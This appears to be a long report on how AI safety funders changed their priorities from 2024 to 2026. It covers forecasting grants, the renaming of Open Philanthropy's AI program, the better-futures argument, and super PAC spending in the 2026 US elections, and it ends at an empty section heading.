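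Numerical forecasts are appealing because people can check them. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, their expected score is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of either 100% or 60%. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

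By early 2026 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, was taking proposals for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. It planned to spend $8 million to $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It expected AI companies to fix obvious errors, such as invented court cases, because such errors drive customers away. Subtle biases may not hurt sales, so companies have less reason to remove them.

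It wanted projects such as a "fact tracer", which follows a claim's sources back to the original. It also wanted tests of whether models' explanations of their answers are accurate. A researcher could ask a model to justify an answer, change the factor cited in the explanation, and see whether the answer changes. The staff worried that this work might also make AI more capable, but judged that the amounts were small and that more truthful models would reduce risk overall.

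Applications closed in early February. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the whole Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either notice. It still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including its main AI fund, so forecasting projects must now compete for funding with the rest of its AI work.

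### Whether forecasting improved any decisions

A former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold estimated in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs expert surveys and tournaments. The forecaster knew of no result from this work comparable to getting hens out of cages or saving lives from malaria, and suspected that donors kept funding forecasting because it is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

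The institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute had influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but that most details were confidential. In one public example, forecasters in a tournament the institute ran predicted that AI models would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, which helped prompt Open Philanthropy to ask for proposals for better tests.

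That effect is real but modest, and it shows a grantee influencing its own funder, not a government or company. Confidential evidence may persuade donors who can see it, but it gives everyone else little basis for judgment. The chief executive reasonably compared the institute to a think tank, whose influence is also hard to trace. The critic asked for more direct proof than is usually expected of think tanks, but a field that promises measurable accuracy should be able to measure its usefulness better than most of them can.

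The chief executive also conceded that experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, often underestimate AI progress. Superforecasters tend to think AI is less dangerous than safety donors do, and one commenter called their estimate of a 1% chance of extinction from AI "ludicrous". Donors would learn nothing from forecasting if they accepted only predictions they already agreed with, but if these forecasters keep underestimating what AI can do, donors have a good reason to give their low estimates of the danger less weight.

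### Two tools and how well they work

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, compares the accuracy of AI systems' predictions with that of people's. The trend in 2026 suggested that AI could match the best human forecasters in about a year. The institute's chief executive expected this to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. Officials could then ask about the exact policy they were considering, such as how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. ForecastBench does not measure how well officials use forecasts.

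Squiggle, a programming language from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), helps people calculate with uncertain numbers. Suppose a training program will probably cost $50,000 to $100,000 and train 10 to 40 people. Dividing the extremes gives $1,250 to $10,000 per person, which is too wide because the lowest cost and the highest attendance will rarely occur together. Squiggle instead combines the full range of possibilities. If each input range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the two are independent, its middle estimate is about $3,500 per person, with a 90% range of roughly $1,600 to $7,700.

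QURI stopped developing new software in 2026, when its founder left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the founder wrote that researchers still use Squiggle and an earlier tool, Guesstimate. This suggests that they find the tools helpful, but it does not show that the tools improve their conclusions. The founder also thought that better language models had made the case for Squiggle less clear.

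QURI had received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving, but its founder also found fundraising hard because most effective altruist funders now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biosecurity. The Future Fund and then Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund had taken an interest in this kind of work, but both closed fairly quickly.

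Some donors still fund work on public reasoning. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $750,000 for the forecasting site Metaculus and $170,000 for Sage Future, which builds forecasting tools. It also gave a total of $444,000 to the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Meaning Alignment Institute and the Plurality Institute. These five grants came to about 4% of the round. In November 2026, Manifold Markets announced that a group of donors had agreed to give it $275,000.

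Cheap AI forecasting could also add to the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An official who checks an AI system's reasoning may understand a decision better and keep more control over it, but one who accepts its forecasts because they are usually right has handed over part of the decision. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell these two situations apart as an open research question. Accuracy tests alone cannot answer it, because officials could hand over more decisions while the forecasts kept improving.

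### Smaller programs for human reasoning

The Future of Life Foundation, a sister organization of the Future of Life Institute, tried to bring new people into the field through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. The fellowship offered $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 to develop pilot projects that used AI to help people reason and coordinate. The foundation thought such work "could be decisive in averting existential risk". Stipends for 20 fellows would cost between $500,000 and $1 million, a small sum given how important the foundation thought the work could be.

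In May 2025, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group, and the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, announced $1 million for "truth-seeking" AI (FIRE, 2025). They feared that AI systems would quietly suppress dissenting views or flatter people until they stopped asking questions. Possible projects included an AI that challenges its user's assumptions and a public arena where models debate before a live audience.

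Part of the $1 million was computing credit. Grants were typically $1,000 to $10,000, and each team had 90 days to build a working prototype with openly available code. This is a cheap way to try many ideas, but 90 days is too short to find out whether a tool makes people better informed. Coefficient Giving had asked for experiments on that question shortly before it wound down its forecasting program.

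## How funders redrew the limits of safety work, 2025 to 2026

On October 15, 2025, Open Philanthropy changed the name of its AI program from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI." The old name dated from Karnofsky's early years of making the case for research on accidents. Two weeks before the change, Open Philanthropy had announced that Good Ventures would consider work on digital minds, a topic that fit the old name poorly.

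### The reasons for the new name

Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) says the program's old name no longer covered everything it hoped to fund. The name had also led some people to think that Open Philanthropy opposed AI, or technological progress in general, even though it was a major funder of scientific research. It also left no obvious place for projects meant to increase the benefits of AI. Open Philanthropy could have described those projects as reducing "the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes", but thought a clearer name would serve readers better.

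The concern about seeming hostile to AI suggests that outside criticism affected how Open Philanthropy described its work. Since 2023, technology investors had accused safety donors of obstructing progress.

Open Philanthropy's grants changed less than the name. Most of the money would still go to preventing the worst outcomes. Open Philanthropy argued that markets neglect this work because everyone benefits whether or not they pay, that companies in a race have reason to spend too little on safety, and that governments had reacted slowly. It was not leaving any area of grantmaking or changing how it judged applications, though it expected to broaden its AI grants over time.

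Open Philanthropy also reassured AI safety researchers that it had not changed its mind about loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct AI systems. It still found human extinction from this "scarily plausible" and wanted "emergency brake" mechanisms and clear plans for what AI companies would do at the most dangerous moments. But it said its priorities differed from those of someone who thought this risk far outweighed all others.

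Muehlhauser, who led the governance team, was more worried than that wording suggests. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that, by his own reasoning since 2010, everyone would probably die or lose almost all power if anyone built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under conditions close to today's. He was less sure once he took other people's views into account. So at least one leader of the wider program still thought the original danger was serious.

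The new name also described a change already under way. Open Philanthropy's earlier call for field-building projects, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, had listed information security and the economics of AI alongside alignment as fields that might matter for "navigating transformative AI".

### The argument for better futures

Part of Open Philanthropy's interest in good outcomes came from "better futures", an argument that the philosopher William MacAskill published with Forethought in August 2025. Donors who care about the long term mostly try to prevent extinction or AI takeover. MacAskill thinks that even if they succeed, the future will probably be much worse than it could have been.

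Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives this century multiplied by how good the future will be if it does. Survival means avoiding any catastrophe that destroys nearly all the future's value. The model expresses how good the future will be as a percentage of the best future that people could realistically achieve.

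MacAskill's example has an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best one, so the expected value is 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future ideal without changing the chance of survival would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even improving the future from 10% to 12.5% of the best one would be worth as much as removing all risk of extinction.

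The first row of the table is MacAskill's example, and the other two show how the result changes for someone with different expectations.

| Chance of survival | Value of the future after survival | Gain from certain survival | Gain from an ideal future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 50% | 50% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 20% | 50% | 40 points | 10 points |

If humanity's chance of survival is higher than the share of its potential that survivors would achieve, there is more to gain from improving the future than from preventing catastrophe, because the lower number has more room to rise. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that this argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. But even someone who gave humanity only a 20% chance of survival would have more to gain from improving the future if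 they expected survivors to achieve 10% of what they could.

MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, adds that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems, because a world that needs rescuing is probably in bad shape. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best one. The badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If a donor's project did prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one. The saved future is then worth 1.9% of the best one on average, compared with 10% if the two worlds were still equally likely.

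MacAskill thinks the argument for funding neglected areas is most likely to fail because donors cannot find anything useful to pay for. A single company or foundation can pay for alignment research, but rights for AI systems or rules for settling space would need laws and perhaps treaties. New fields also take years to build, and MacAskill thinks the neglected ones look better if AI that can do most of what people can is at least three years away. Coefficient Giving's staff had come to expect transformative AI sooner, which weakens the case for starting slow new fields. MacAskill claims only that the neglected areas and alignment are of roughly similar priority, and Open Philanthropy promised no particular split between them.

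The argument may also make little difference to most grants. *Propose a debate topic* records a week-long debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025 over whether to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which people survive. In *jackva's Quick takes*, one member objected that few projects clearly serve only one of these aims, and that debating the trade-off in public alienates possible allies.

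The first half of that objection is mostly right. MacAskill's list of promising subjects includes AI-enabled coups, tools for better reasoning and the legal rights of AI systems. Donors had already funded related work for other reasons, so the better futures argument mainly gave them a shared justification for it. The case for funding work on the governance of deep space, a minor interest of the FTX Future Fund, depends much more on the argument.

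### From AI character to global health

MacAskill's list also includes the character of AI systems. Even if alignment research succeeds, developers still have to decide how they want a system to behave, for example how honest it should be with a user who wants flattery, or when it should refuse an order from its developer. Companies write some of these decisions into a model specification, such as the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude.

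In late 2025, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* listed better model specifications among the gaps where Coefficient Giving had not received promising applications. By May 2026, Muehlhauser had named AI character as one of the subjects that would get its own strategy and search for founders.

Another of those subjects was strategic communications. Coefficient Giving's governance team sought someone to fund polling, media campaigns, advertising, coalitions and training for spokespeople in *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, a job advertisement that closed in January 2026. The team thought societies could not manage transformative AI well unless the public and decision-makers understood it much better. Muehlhauser had called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He also thought most concrete progress so far, such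 as export controls on chips, had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. A communications program therefore makes sense as an addition to that work but would be a poor replacement for it.

In June 2026, Mousa, a program officer on the global health side of Coefficient Giving, announced a call for proposals on health and wellbeing "in an era of transformative AI". That side of the organization had mostly ignored transformative AI until then. Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10 million to $30 million on the call, or 1% to 3% of what it planned to spend on AI safety that year.

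The call was based on several possible futures. AI might compress decades of medical research into a few years. Clinical trials, regulators and delivery would then delay new treatments more than a lack of discoveries would, and poor countries might need more capacity to run trials before the treatments arrived. AI might also take over the call-center and software work that some of these countries sell abroad. Those countries would lose a common route to growth and some of the wage taxes that pay for health care.

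| Size of grant | An example Coefficient Giving gave |
|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | A map of which jobs in poorer countries AI could replace |
| $100,000 to $1 million | Research on how governments could raise money as wage taxes shrink |
| $1 million to $10 million | A team inside a government that redesigns cash payments for people whose work AI disrupts |

Coefficient Giving limited the call to outcomes that were "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous". The Navigating Transformative AI fund would continue to cover catastrophic risks. The call also excluded projects that only use AI as a tool, which could seek funding from the regular health programs instead. For example, an app that helps a clinic diagnose malaria would not qualify, but a plan to help regulators handle a surge in AI-designed malaria drugs might.

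A much smaller program applied the same idea to animal advocacy. *Request for proposals for AI x animals*, which closed in April 2026, thanks Coefficient Giving, The Navigation Fund and the Stray Dog Institute for their contributions. The organizers thought they could spend about $500,000 well. They wanted to help the animal movement prepare for new forms of exploitation and find openings in policy and alternative proteins.

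### The harms that remain outside

Open Philanthropy's 2024 governance call had left out most research on discrimination. The global health call included some of it. Its examples included helping regulators in poorer countries oversee gig platforms and automated hiring, and tracking the income and hours of content moderators and other outsourced workers. But the call's purpose was to prepare for a world that AI has drastically changed. Projects to compensate people whom today's software has treated unfairly, or to measure how much water a data center takes from a town, would still fit poorly under either call.

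AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the social effects of automated systems, works on many of these subjects. Müller and Spielkamp make its case against the safety donors in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, arguing that the donors' method fixes the result in advance. If a donor counts a 1% chance of saving a trillion future people as equal to saving 10 billion, a policy that protects 10 million people today will always rank lower. Müller and Spielkamp add that the 1% usually comes from asking people for their opinions, since nobody has observed repeated trials of a new technology ending the world. They also object that a benefit elsewhere, however large, cannot cancel out people's rights.

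The better futures argument is open to the same complaint about false precision. MacAskill thinks that, on reasonable estimates, the problem of a disappointing future is anywhere from 1.9 to 9,801 times as large as the problem of extinction. A range that wide is little help in deciding how to divide a budget. He also says that people should separately weigh their duties to those alive now, which the model leaves out.

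Müller and Spielkamp make a more practical argument: violations of people's rights could weaken democracy, a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate with other countries, and countries that cannot cooperate could fail to stop a catastrophe. They think donors neglect this path because it is harder to model than a rogue AI system, though they admit that the claim of bias needs more evidence. Longview's call on extreme power concentration addressed part of this path, but a project could not qualify just by protecting rights for their own sake.

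Their suspicion that a focus on long-term risks suits AI companies is less convincing. They argue that worrying about superintelligence costs the companies nothing in the near term. But safety donors have also funded work on regulation, and MIRI, one of their grantees, wants a halt that would be very expensive for the companies.

### The fear of dilution

Some of the people most worried about extinction think the field is already too broad. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* claims that this group first used the name "AI safety", gave it up when people with smaller concerns adopted it, and then lost "AI alignment" in the same way. Funders also use "AI safety" differently. Longview called it "adjacent" to its own work on power concentration, while Coefficient Giving used the term for most of its AI grants.

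*What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, argues that no widely used definition of "alignment research" or "AI safety" still picks out work that is reliably good for the world. If that is right, funders cannot reliably identify such work by returning to an older, narrower label.

*PSA*, a June 2026 post, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. The exceptions it lists are the Alignment Research Center, probably a new organization called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. It argues that most other people in AI safety do indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, studying how models behave and advising on policy.

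One response, also titled *PSA*, put the number of people doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred. It included research on today's models, such as methods for supervising them and for understanding how they generalize, because many of the lessons should still apply to stronger models. The two sides mostly disagree about whether those lessons will apply. But the response conceded that much more had been invested in gradual improvements than in methods that would keep working however capable AI became.

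New subjects such as AI welfare and global health are unlikely to be the main cause of the shortage, because most of the indirect work on the list is technical or concerns policy. The growth in technical funding also suggests that they are not the main cause. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises fellowships on the funder's technical team, puts the team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million, about three times the 2024 total.

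*A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists 323 events, such as grants, papers and new organizations, from 2005 to mid-2026. Technical safety makes up about 60% of the events since 2024. Philosophical and strategic foundations, including theories of idealized agents, fell from 67% of the events up to 2013 to 6% of those since 2024. The count reflects what its compiler looked for, and only nine events date from 2013 or earlier. Still, it suggests that the field moved from theoretical work mainly to experiments on real models.

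Wider priorities could still dilute funders' work on alignment by dividing their attention, which Good Ventures' leaders were already short of in 2024. A program officer who spends a month on public opinion has less time to look for alignment theorists, even if there is money for both. How much this matters depends on whether new staff bring new expertise or existing staff split their time further.

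The field had not agreed on a narrow mission before the funders widened theirs. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them disagreed with the standard views than the interviewer had expected. The sample is too small to measure opinion across the field, but it shows that the disagreement existed before 2025.

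Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, raised an older complaint in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists had long overestimated how far off advanced AI was and underestimated the chance that it would end in ruin, and that these beliefs had steered the field. He asked readers to correct him. If he was right, funding a wider range of subjects would not remove the underlying problem, which was one funder's influence over everyone else's assumptions.

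### How the limits affect applicants and careers

Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser and several readers argued about how much a funder's limits influence what other people do. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. One reader estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced, and argued that its reluctance would therefore discourage founders from working with the political right. Muehlhauser disputed the figure. He said other donors had millions of dollars for such projects, perhaps tens of millions, and that after years of searching his team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend.

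Both could be right. A shortage of good applications can be partly a result of funders' limits, because people rarely spend months planning a project they expect nobody to fund. Another reader thought that someone who learned the main donor would not support a subject might take a well-paid job and donate to it instead. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence of how often this happens.

There is better evidence that applicants learn what funders want to hear. In its governance call, Open Philanthropy wrote that familiarity with the perspective behind its AI grants would probably improve an applicant's chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. It did not plan to give feedback on most first applications, so applicants rejected without feedback could learn only from the wording of the call and the grants other people received.

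Universities help their staff apply for this funding. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a seminar that introduced faculty to Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences and explained the available grants. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* advised faculty to study the example projects in the global health call before applying. The University of Ghana's *Implications of transformative Artificial Intelligence (AI) for global health and economic prosperity* (2026) brought the same call to researchers far from the field's usual centers, in line with Coefficient Giving's request for people new to the subject.

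Short forms probably strengthen the effect. One reader of Mousa's announcement asked how much of the case for a project had to fit into the first form's 2,000 characters (about 300 words). An applicant whose idea is unlike the examples must use some of that space to explain why it belongs, which leaves less for the plan. This doesn't prove that anyone changes their research to suit a call, since some people may just relabel work they would have done anyway. Telling the difference would require comparing what the same teams proposed to different funders with what they later did, but funders rarely publish the applications.

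The effect on careers is easier to see. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field's institutions, so they may rarely encounter other views of what is worth studying. *The soul of EA is in trouble* argues that effective altruist field-building programs have always, to some degree, judged their success mainly by how many people move into AI. By that measure, someone who would do more good working on animal welfare looks like a failure of the program.

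Kulveit reports that the Prague group, whose work did not fit the usual categories, had trouble keeping people and raising money from 2023 to 2025, then started growing quickly once its funding increased in 2026. This is one group's account of itself, but the order of events is what one would expect if a lack of money had been holding it back.

Training programs have not kept up with funders' wider priorities. By one estimate, about 20 research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while the few programs for people who want to run organizations or build the field lead to five or ten hires a year. Coefficient Giving now wants founders, security engineers and campaigners as well as researchers. For the strategic communications job, it preferred but did not require knowledge of transformative AI, and it expected many of the strongest candidates to be new to philanthropy.

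## Whether to fund lobbying and political campaigns, 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving's plan to fund polls, advertising and coalitions brought it close to politics. A donor who wants new AI laws can go further by paying people to lobby for particular bills or helping to elect the politicians who will vote on them. Whether to do so became a pressing question for safety donors after a California bill failed in 2024 and the AI industry began spending heavily on American elections.

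### What US law allows

Under US tax law, lobbying means trying to pass or defeat a specific piece of legislation, either by contacting lawmakers or by urging the public to contact them. Advising an agency on its rules does not count as lobbying, nor does a fair study of a bill, even if the study reaches a firm conclusion. Safety donors could therefore fund most of their policy research without approaching the limits on lobbying. Campaigning for or against candidates is subject to separate, stricter rules.

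The table shows what happens to a $10 million donation to each of four kinds of organization, assuming the organization has no other money and spends it all within a year.

| Who receives the $10 million | Most it can spend on lobbying | Most it can spend on campaigns | Does the public learn who gave it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, usually financed by one family or company | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
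| Public charity, such as a think tank | $650,000 | Nothing | Usually not |
| Social welfare organization, also called a 501(c)(4) | $10 million | A little under $5 million | Usually not |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | $10 million | Yes |

A private foundation owes a heavy tax on anything it spends on lobbying. But it can give unrestricted money to a public charity, which can then lobby within its own limit. Under the test that many charities choose, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of yearly spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million. A charity that spends $10 million a year can therefore spend $650,000 on lobbying. Public charities cannot pay for election campaigns, so neither could the donor-advised fund that paid most of Open Philanthropy's grants, which belonged to a public charity.

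A social welfare organization can lobby without limit. It can also campaign, as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Lawyers often take this to mean that it must spend less than half of its money on campaigning. Its donors get no tax deduction for their gifts.

A super PAC can raise unlimited sums from people and companies to support or oppose candidates, but it cannot give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one. It has to name its donors, but if one of them is a social welfare organization, the public record may show only the organization and not who funded it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing their sources.

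Companies can also set up ordinary political action committees, which give directly to candidates. Anthropic formed one in April 2026. Its employees can each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Raising $20 million this way in one year would take 4,000 employees giving the maximum.

Federal law bars foreign citizens from spending on American elections unless they are permanent residents, which presumably rules out Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian. The law does not stop them from funding research or public education.

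### From a vetoed bill to rival super PACs

California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

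Safety donors had funded some of this kind of work. An early tally of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round lists $1.62 million for the lobbying arm, including $1.12 million paid as advances. Supporters of the bill had won over most legislators but not the governor, and some of them thought this showed they needed more political strength.

The industry's supporters organized first. In August 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The PAC wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor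 AI Safety* (2026).

Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a very large fund, spending it against candidates who favor strict rules, and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. If this works, other politicians avoid the subject because they fear being targeted next.

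Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, started Public First a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its main group, Public First Action, is a social welfare organization linked to two super PACs, one for each party. It supports more openness from AI companies and limits on chip exports, and it opposes overriding state AI laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

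Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any election, although Bloomberg Government described the first gift in a headline as money for candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network.

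Even a restricted gift like Anthropic's can allow the recipient to spend more on campaigning. Suppose a social welfare organization has $60 million in unrestricted money and must keep campaigning below half of its budget. It can spend almost $30 million on elections. If a company then gives it $40 million for education only, its budget rises to $100 million, and it can spend almost $50 million of its unrestricted money on elections. There is no evidence that Anthropic intended this or that Public First Action came close to the limit, but the effect matters for donors who want to stay out of elections.

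Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of this had arrived in the previous ten days, and that the organizers attributed those donations to anger at the industry's spending against candidates who supported regulation.

### The 2026 primaries and midterms

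Most of that anger came from one race. In June, Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge's count, from federal records, is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for both sides, but still more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

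Bores lost to Micah Lasher, even though safety donors had outspent their opponents by almost two to one. But Leading the Future had not gained an ally, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group's spending may still have discouraged other legislators from writing bills like the RAISE Act, though the money that then went to the other side probably weakened this effect.

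Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It spent $200,000 supporting Congressman Nathaniel Moran, which is hard to explain as an attempt to prevent regulation because he had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. By mid-October, Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million, far less than planned, and had a little over $20 million left.

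Safety groups added money in the last weeks. Hashim and Irwin report that a new super PAC, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending, and that another, Guardrails Alliance, had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener, who was now running for Congress.

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. On November 3, she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures the same day. Democrats won control of Congress, and in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centers with helping them in several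 important races.

AI super PACs on both sides spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI money from that of a bad year for Republicans.

### The case for paying

Supporters of political spending argue that the industry will otherwise decide the rules by itself. The Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million from AI companies, their executives and investors to political groups ahead of the midterms. It also noted that spending continues after an election through lobbying. A think tank's report will have little influence on a politician who expects to face a well-financed opponent for following its advice.

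That $180 million includes Anthropic's gifts, however, so it overstates the lead held by opponents of regulation, who may not have led at all in the primaries. If Leading the Future's network had spent $28.4 million on all races by mid-October, Public First must have supplied at least $22 million of the $50.7 million that went into the primaries. This undermines the claim that safety groups are hopelessly outspent in elections. But they could match the industry partly because donors had decided to fund them, and they have no permanent lobbying staffs comparable to the companies'.

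Another reason to spend now is that Congress and the states are writing their first AI laws, and a first law is often hard to change once companies have adapted to it. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive called creating AI guardrails a "really natural role for philanthropy", arguing that government would not move as fast and companies should not regulate themselves. He was defending work on guardrails in general, which a donor could also support through research.

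Advocates reply that research alone does not pass bills. SB 1047 is their best example, because extensive research on catastrophic risk and support from well-known scientists did not prevent the veto. However, research did contribute to a later law. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on advanced AI, which came out in June 2025. Wiener drew on it for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The report mattered only because a legislator was ready to use it and advocates kept pressing the issue after the veto. A donor can reasonably conclude that advocacy and research are more effective together.

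### The case against

Many safety donors fear that political spending will make AI safety the cause of one party. A law passed with only one party's votes may not survive the next election. Both large networks tried to avoid becoming partisan by setting up separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and in July Public First Action started a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Leading the Future had also sought donors from both parties, but Hashim and Irwin argue that its partisan moves then drove some of them away.

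Party politics can also stop a bill that has support from both parties. Before the midterms, House Democrats signaled that they would oppose GAAIA, a federal AI bill, because they did not want to give Republicans a success. Hashim concluded in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that safety advocates would not decide the bill's fate. This is a reason to doubt how much advocacy can achieve, but it also suggests that AI would have become partisan even if advocates had stayed out of politics. Advocates with allies in both parties at least have a chance to make such bills less partisan.

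A donor who funds campaigns may also make people less likely to trust the experts that donor supports. Politico's 2023 reporting on Horizon fellows showed that critics could see a political motive even where the program denied having one. A lawmaker who learns that the same donor funded a study of AI licensing and an attack ad might well dismiss the study. The Campaign Legal Center already groups Anthropic with OpenAI under "Big AI", although the two companies' money often supported opposite sides.

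Nobody appears to have measured how much such links reduce trust. A donor can limit the damage by using different organizations for research and campaigns and disclosing the gifts to both. Disclosure helps people judge the work for themselves, but it removes the privacy that draws some donors to social welfare organizations.

The evidence of backlash is better, though it comes from the other side. Leading the Future's attacks on Bores helped Public First raise money, angered OpenAI's employees and led at least one major donor to regret contributing. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Safety groups had the advantage of supporting regulation that voters wanted. They could face the same backlash if they spent heavily on something unpopular, or if voters came to see them as another set of technology billionaires.

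The evidence that campaign money changes results is weak, and super PACs can make it look stronger by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to support candidates who lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, though most of the money came from crypto.

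Losing a race does not prove that the money had no effect, since the candidate might have done worse without it. Field experiments are more informative. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 of them and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people chose in general elections. They did find effects in primaries, where voters cannot just choose their party. This fits the AI networks' decision to spend mostly on primaries, but the Bores race shows that spending $15 million on a primary does not guarantee success.

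Campaign spending may also influence sitting lawmakers. White argues that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and that its losses reduced this fear. If so, safety groups might still benefit from showing legislators that someone will defend them, even when the defense fails. This is plausible but hard to test, because the effect would appear mainly in which bills legislators dare to introduce.

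The arguments against funding campaigns are stronger than those against funding lobbying. A lobbyist can work with whoever wins, help draft a bill and return the next year, while money given to a losing candidate achieves little. Most safety donors would therefore probably do best to fund steady lobbying and public education, and to spend on campaigns only in a few primaries where a legislator is attacked for having supported an AI safety law.

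### Coefficient Giving's policy director and its rule on company shares

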